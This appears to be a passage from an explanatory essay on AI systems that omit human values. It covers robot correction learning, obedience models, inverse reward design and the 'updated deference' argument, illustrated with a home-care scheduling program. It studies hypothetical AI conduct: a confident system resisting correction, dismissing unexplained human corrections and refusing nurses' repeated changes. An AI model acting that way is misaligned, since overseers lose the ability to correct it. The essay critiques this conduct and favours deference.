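The first person clearly wants the cup lower. The second person used ten times the effort needed to lower the cup that far, so they probably had a different aim. *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018), an earlier paper on the method, describes such a case. A woman pushes the robot's arm away from her body, which also brings it a little closer to the table. The robot has no feature for distance from people, so if it trusted every push, it would learn to keep the cup low.

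With the new method, the robot changes its weights in proportion to the probability that its features explain the push. The size of β̂ means little by itself because it depends on λ, so Bobu and colleagues collected pushes whose purpose they knew and measured which values of β̂ are typical when the robot has the relevant feature and when it doesn't.

### What happened with real people

In one experiment, 12 people guided a robot arm by hand as it carried a coffee cup from a shelf to a table, past a laptop. The robot's three features were efficient movement, closeness to the table and distance from the laptop. When participants had to keep the cup away from the laptop, 10 of the 12 demonstrations gave the robot high confidence in the correct weights. When they had to keep it away from their own bodies, which the robot had no feature for, the robot ended with low confidence in every set of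 weights.

Two variations were less successful. When the person was in a different place, some paths that avoided their body also avoided the laptop. This correlation hid the missing feature, and the robot concluded with high confidence that the person cared about the laptop. In the other, people had to keep the cup close to the table, which the robot did have a feature for. The best path according to that feature drops to the table at once and stays there, but most people lowered the cup gradually, so a single demonstration looked poorly explained. All 12 demonstrations together still pointed to the right feature.

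Another experiment, with 12 new participants, tested learning from pushes by comparing the method with one that treated every push as reliable. When the robot had the relevant feature, the two methods performed about equally well. When it didn't, the new method ended significantly closer to the path people wanted. Participants also reported less unintended learning, such as having to undo the effects of their own corrections. But they did not rate the new method significantly better at doing the task the way they wanted or at understanding what they wanted, which makes sense, because it only keeps the robot from learning the wrong lesson and doesn't add a feature for what the person cares about.

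Bobu and colleagues suggest that when β̂ is low, a robot working together with someone could stop and ask for clarification. A robot assisting someone nearby could dismiss the corrections it can't explain and carry on. Dismissal protects the robot's existing weights, but it is the wrong response to an omission, because the unexplained corrections are evidence that something is missing. If the home-care program did the same, it would discard every change that nurses made for companionship and keep the changes they made for medical reasons.

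### Missing, faulty or just noise?

When a robot's features explain a person's correction poorly, the robot may lack a feature, or it may have the feature but fail to apply it in a new situation. In *Diagnosing and Augmenting Feature Representations in Correctional Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Lourenço, Bobu and colleagues (2023) describe a way to tell these cases apart, which they tried on a simulated arm. For example, the robot has learned to avoid a laptop that always stood in the same place. After somebody moves the laptop, a person pushes the arm away from the laptop's new position, where none of the robot's features has any effect.

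The robot shifts both its planned path and the corrected path back to where the laptop used to be, and recomputes the features there. In the simulation, the laptop feature fell from 20.13 on the planned path to 18.6 on the corrected one, while the feature for a nearby vase was zero on both. The laptop feature therefore explained the push, and the robot moved it to the new position. If no shifted feature explains the push, the robot asks the person to demonstrate a new feature. The procedure assumes that each push concerns only one feature.

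In the home-care example, the program may have learned about patients' need for company from a "lives alone" box that is missing from the new form. A tester could fill in the old form for the patients whose schedules nurses have changed. If the program's schedules then match the nurses' changes, it has the concern but needs another way to tell who lives alone. If they still differ, it probably lacks the concern.

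Both papers leave open whether low confidence comes from a missing feature or from a wrong model of how people behave. The table demonstrations show how a wrong model can be the cause, since people lowered the cup in a way that the model of a nearly optimal person didn't predict.

Suppose a nurse chooses between the long and short visits of the scoring example for 100 patients. She picks long visits for the 30 who have no visitors and short visits for the other 70. The program's records don't distinguish the two groups, so it treats her decisions as the same choice made 100 times. Short visits score 0.9 points higher, and the β that best fits a 30% rate of long visits is about 0.94. That value describes a slightly careless nurse whose choices usually match the program's scoring. If we add company to the score with a weight of 2, all 100 of her choices are the highest-scoring ones.

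Asking the nurses about the same patients again would help to separate the explanations. A nurse who picked at random, choosing one option 30% of the time and the other 70%, would make the same choice in both rounds only 58% of the time (0.3² + 0.7²). A nurse with a reason would repeat nearly all her choices. Repetition rules out random error but not habit, since a nurse who always keeps last week's schedule would also repeat her choices. The tester could check for habit by changing which schedule is the standing one.

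### From unexplained choices to a named concern

Once the tester knows that something is missing, the next step is to find out what it is. Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019) solved the same problem for a theory of human moral judgment in *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization*. They used about 15 million decisions from the Moral Machine, an online experiment that asked people which of two groups a self-driving car should kill if it can't avoid both. In the decisions they used, both groups were pedestrians.

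The starting theory gave each of 20 kinds of character, such as a girl, a doctor or a dog, a fixed value. It added up the values on each side, then applied one penalty if saving that side required the car to swerve and another if the pedestrians were crossing illegally. The cases where the theory differed most from people's choices can be a poor guide to what it lacked, because in a large dataset the biggest differences are often errors in the data. In the case with the largest difference, 99.4% of 649 people had apparently chosen to kill four humans instead of a dog and three cats. In 44 similar cases, between 11% and 26% had chosen to kill the humans.

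Scientific regret minimization, as they call their method, avoids this trap in four steps:

1. Train a flexible model, here a neural network, to predict people's choices from the same information.
2. Find the cases where the theory differs most from the network. These are choices that the theory gets wrong although they are predictable.
3. Have a person study those cases, work out what they share, and add it to the theory.
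4. Repeat until the theory predicts about as well as the network.

The theory's predictions differed most from the network's when a human was crossing illegally and an animal was crossing legally. In the five cases with the largest differences, the theory predicted that 64% to 75% of people would let the car hit the human, because the two penalties together outweighed the human's higher value, but only 20% to 37% did. The theory lacked a rule that people should be saved before animals, whatever the other circumstances.

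| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Starting theory | 75.6% |
| With six contrasts, such as humans against animals and young against old | 76.0% |
| With further contrasts | 76.4% |
| With combinations of two considerations | 76.4% |
| With combinations of three | 76.8% |
| Neural network | 76.8% |

The starting theory was only 1.2 points less accurate than the network, even though it lacked a preference as basic as saving humans over animals. A model can therefore agree closely with people overall while lacking a concern that decides a small share of cases.

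Later rounds found subtler patterns, and Agrawal and colleagues tested three of them in new experiments. In one, people had to choose between saving a human and saving a dog. They saved criminals 11% to 28% less often than they saved a homeless man, an old man or another adult man. All 18 comparisons were statistically significant. Few people would want a car to copy that choice. The method shows what people weigh, but somebody still has to decide which findings are omissions in the machine and which are human errors.

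In the home-care example, the program's score would take the place of the theory, and the nurses' choices would be the data. A flexible model would learn to predict those choices from the notes. The tester would then read the notes on patients for whom the flexible model predicts the nurse's choice and the program's score doesn't. If most of those patients have no visitors, an attentive tester may notice. The flexible model would need the full notes as input, not just the fields the program uses, because it can't pick up on anything its inputs leave out.

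The Moral Machine provided millions of decisions, but a home-care agency might have only a few thousand. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) describes Centaur, a version of the language model Llama 3.1 70B trained further on more than 10 million choices that some 60,000 people had made in 160 psychology experiments. Centaur predicted people's choices better than specialized psychological models in all but one of the experiments compared, so it may be able to serve as the flexible model without a large new dataset.

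The researchers tried this on a study with fewer than 100 participants, who chose between two products, each rated by four experts of differing reliability. The starting theory, proposed by the language model DeepSeek-R1, was that people pick the product with more positive ratings and use the most reliable expert to break ties. On a standard measure of fit, where lower is better, the theory scored 181.7 and Centaur scored 72.5. In the choices that only Centaur predicted, people had picked the product with fewer positive ratings, but a more reliable expert had liked it. When the researchers revised the theory so that expert reliability counted alongside the number of positive ratings in every choice, instead of only in ties, it scored 71.7.

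This finding was about shopping, and the theory being corrected was a short formula. Centaur may not predict a nurse's concern for a lonely patient, especially as its data come mostly from laboratory tasks and Western participants. Like other reference models, a general model may also lack the concern that is missing from the system being tested. Still, a tester could train it further on a few hundred of the nurses' own decisions and check whether it then predicts their other decisions.

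### Obeying an order that fits nothing

Finding a missing concern takes time, and the machine has to act in the meantime. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, ask when a robot should follow an order and when it should do what it infers the person wants. In their model, the person knows what they want but sometimes gives mistaken orders, and the robot estimates their preferences from all the orders so far. If it has the right features, a robot that acts on its best estimate does as well on average as one that always obeys, and better if the person makes mistakes. Over time it follows only the orders that really are best.

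In simulations with ten possible actions, robots that lacked some of the relevant features disobeyed more than they should have, and could do worse than a blindly obedient robot. Robots with extra, irrelevant features were more obedient than they needed to be but still did better than a blindly obedient robot. A designer who isn't sure whether a feature matters should therefore include it.

Milli and colleagues also use orders to detect the problem. An order is *undominated* if at least one set of weights would make it the best action. A robot that estimates preferences by maximum likelihood, a common method, will always follow a person's first order if that order is undominated. So the robot can begin with a trial period in which it obeys every order, while working out whether it would have obeyed each one had it been the first. If it would often have disobeyed, its features probably can't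 account for what the person wants, and it should go on obeying. With a trial of ten orders, this robot did better than the ordinary one when features were missing, and just as well when they weren't.

The nurse's long visits are a dominated order if the program allows only positive weights. Suppose that 3 of the first 10 changes nurses make are long visits like these, and the other 7 would make sense if medical need counted for more. The program would have followed 7 of the 10, so an agency that had set the limit at 9 would keep the nurses in charge. A program that acted on its estimates from the start would refuse the three changes that concern company, however often nurses repeated them.

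### Caution about what the designer never considered

A machine can also use what it knows about how it was designed to be careful before anyone corrects it. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) begins with a designer who wants a robot to reach a target quickly and stay off the grass. She tests her instructions on maps with grass and dirt, and forgets that there might be lava. A robot that takes her instructions literally may drive through the lava.

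Their robot instead treats the instructions as evidence about what she wanted on the maps she had in mind. It considers many possible sets of true weights, and rates each by how well a robot following the instructions on those maps would score under it. Because the maps contain no lava, weights that heavily penalize lava and weights that ignore it are rated equally, so the robot remains uncertain about lava. It then plans for the worst case among the weights that are still plausible, and goes around the lava.

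The same reasoning can be applied to the home-care program. Suppose its designers tested it only on patients with family at home, whose company score was about 0.9, so that its instructions say nothing about how much company matters. The weight could plausibly be 0, 2 or 4. Company is 0.9 with long visits and 0.2 with short ones, and the program counts only the difference from the level in testing:

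| Schedule | Weight 0 | Weight 2 | Weight 4 | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long visits | 8.3 | 8.3 | 8.3 | 8.3 |
| Short visits | 9.2 | 7.8 | 6.4 | 6.4 |

The program chooses the long visits although no one told it that company matters. This result depends on the comparison with testing. If the program simply added the company term to each score, both schedules would do worst at a weight of 0, and the short visits would win. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also noticed this sensitivity. In their trials, measuring from the average conditions in training worked best.

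This kind of caution makes the robot avoid anything new, including good things the designer hadn't thought of, such as a pot of gold. It also works only if the robot can represent what it is uncertain about. In a harder version of the lava test, the robot had no feature for lava and received 50 raw measurements for each square. It still avoided lava, because lava's measurements were unlike those of any terrain it had seen. In another version, a classifier first sorted each square into grass, dirt or target. The method did worse there, because it had to use a weighted sum of the raw measurements to explain paths planned on the sorted map, and also work out how uncertain to be about the weights. Likewise, a program that reads the nurses' full notes could be cautious about patients unlike those in its tests, but one that receives only three numbers per patient couldn't.

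### Does a machine that has learned enough stop deferring?

All these machines accept correction because they are uncertain about what people want. The argument about *updated deference* is that a machine becomes less uncertain as it learns about people's values, and once it is certain, it gains nothing from being corrected. If its values are still wrong at that point, it will resist the corrections that could fix them.

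Suppose the program plans to cut visits. It scores the cut at 10 if it helps patients and −20 if it harms them, and scores stopping the plan at 0. The program can go ahead with the plan or let a manager stop it.

| Probability that the cut helps | Go ahead | Ask a manager who is always right | Ask a manager who is wrong 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4.0 | 8.0 | 7.4 |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 9.4 |
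| 100% | 10.0 | 10.0 | 9.5 |

When the probability is 80%, the program does much better by asking. At 100%, asking a perfect manager adds nothing, and asking one who sometimes makes mistakes lowers the expected score. With the fallible manager, the program stops asking once the probability is above about 97%.

The problem is worse when the program leaves out something people value. If "helps" means lower cost, better punctuality and the same medical care, the program could be right to put the probability at 99%, and more data about those three things would only make it more certain. When a manager objects that patients are lonely, the program is likely to treat the objection as one of the manager's mistakes.

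Milli and colleagues' result supports the argument that a machine that has really learned people's values doesn't need correction, since their robot ends up refusing only mistaken orders. But their proof assumes that the robot can represent people's true preferences, and the robot can't do this if its model omits one of their values. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their method depends on the same assumption.

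Another reply is that the machine should always reserve some probability that something it can't represent matters. In the example, reserving 5% for harm from an unknown source would make the program ask, since asking the fallible manager would then be worth 9.0 and going ahead 8.5. It is hard to keep this reserve from shrinking over years of uneventful schedules. Estimating β would let unexplained corrections build it up again. However, Bobu and colleagues warn that a machine with a rich set of hypotheses can nearly always find one that explains a correction, so it needs many varied corrections to notice that none explains them all. A large language model can represent far more reasons for a nurse's change than their robot could for a push, so this warning applies especially to it.

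A third possibility is to make deference independent of the machine's uncertainty, so that it stops because an authorized person asked it to, even when it calculates that stopping is a mistake. Anthropic's request that its models not undermine human oversight is an example. This avoids the argument, but the machine also follows people's mistaken orders, which lowers the program's score by 0.5 points per plan in the last row of the table. That loss seems small for a system that may lack values nobody has thought to check. Milli and colleagues reach a similar view for the near term, although they hope that robots will eventually decide for themselves when to obey. The harder question is how to train a system to defer this way reliably.

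### When a correction comes in time

A program's obedience to corrections helps only if somebody objects, and the nurse who notices a lonely patient isn't the manager who controls the program. If nurses can't change schedules, or can only approve or reject them without giving a reason, much of what they know never reaches the agency. The program's omission may also keep away the people who would notice it. If the program replaces some visits with phone calls, no nurse sees the patients who are left without visits.

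The harm also has to become visible while people can still undo it. Replacing a flawed proxy along the way works only if reviews keep pace with the changes, and reviewers can't catch a harm that hasn't appeared yet. If isolation takes six months to affect patients' health, monthly health reviews won't detect the harm until then. By that time, the agency may have let go of the nurses it would need to restore the visits.

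Finally, the program has to learn the right rule from the corrections. Suppose that 24 of the 30 patients without visitors are over 85, and so are 14 of the other 70. The program has the patients' ages, and it learns from the nurse's changes to give long visits to everyone over 85. The 24 older patients without visitors now get long visits, but so do 14 patients who don't need them, and nurses may not bother to shorten those. If they don't, they correct only the schedules of the six younger patients without visitors, and the share of schedules they change falls from 30% to 6%. The agency could easily conclude that the program now takes company into account. Testing it on two notes about the same 70-year-old that differ only in whether the patient has visitors would show that it still gives company no weight.
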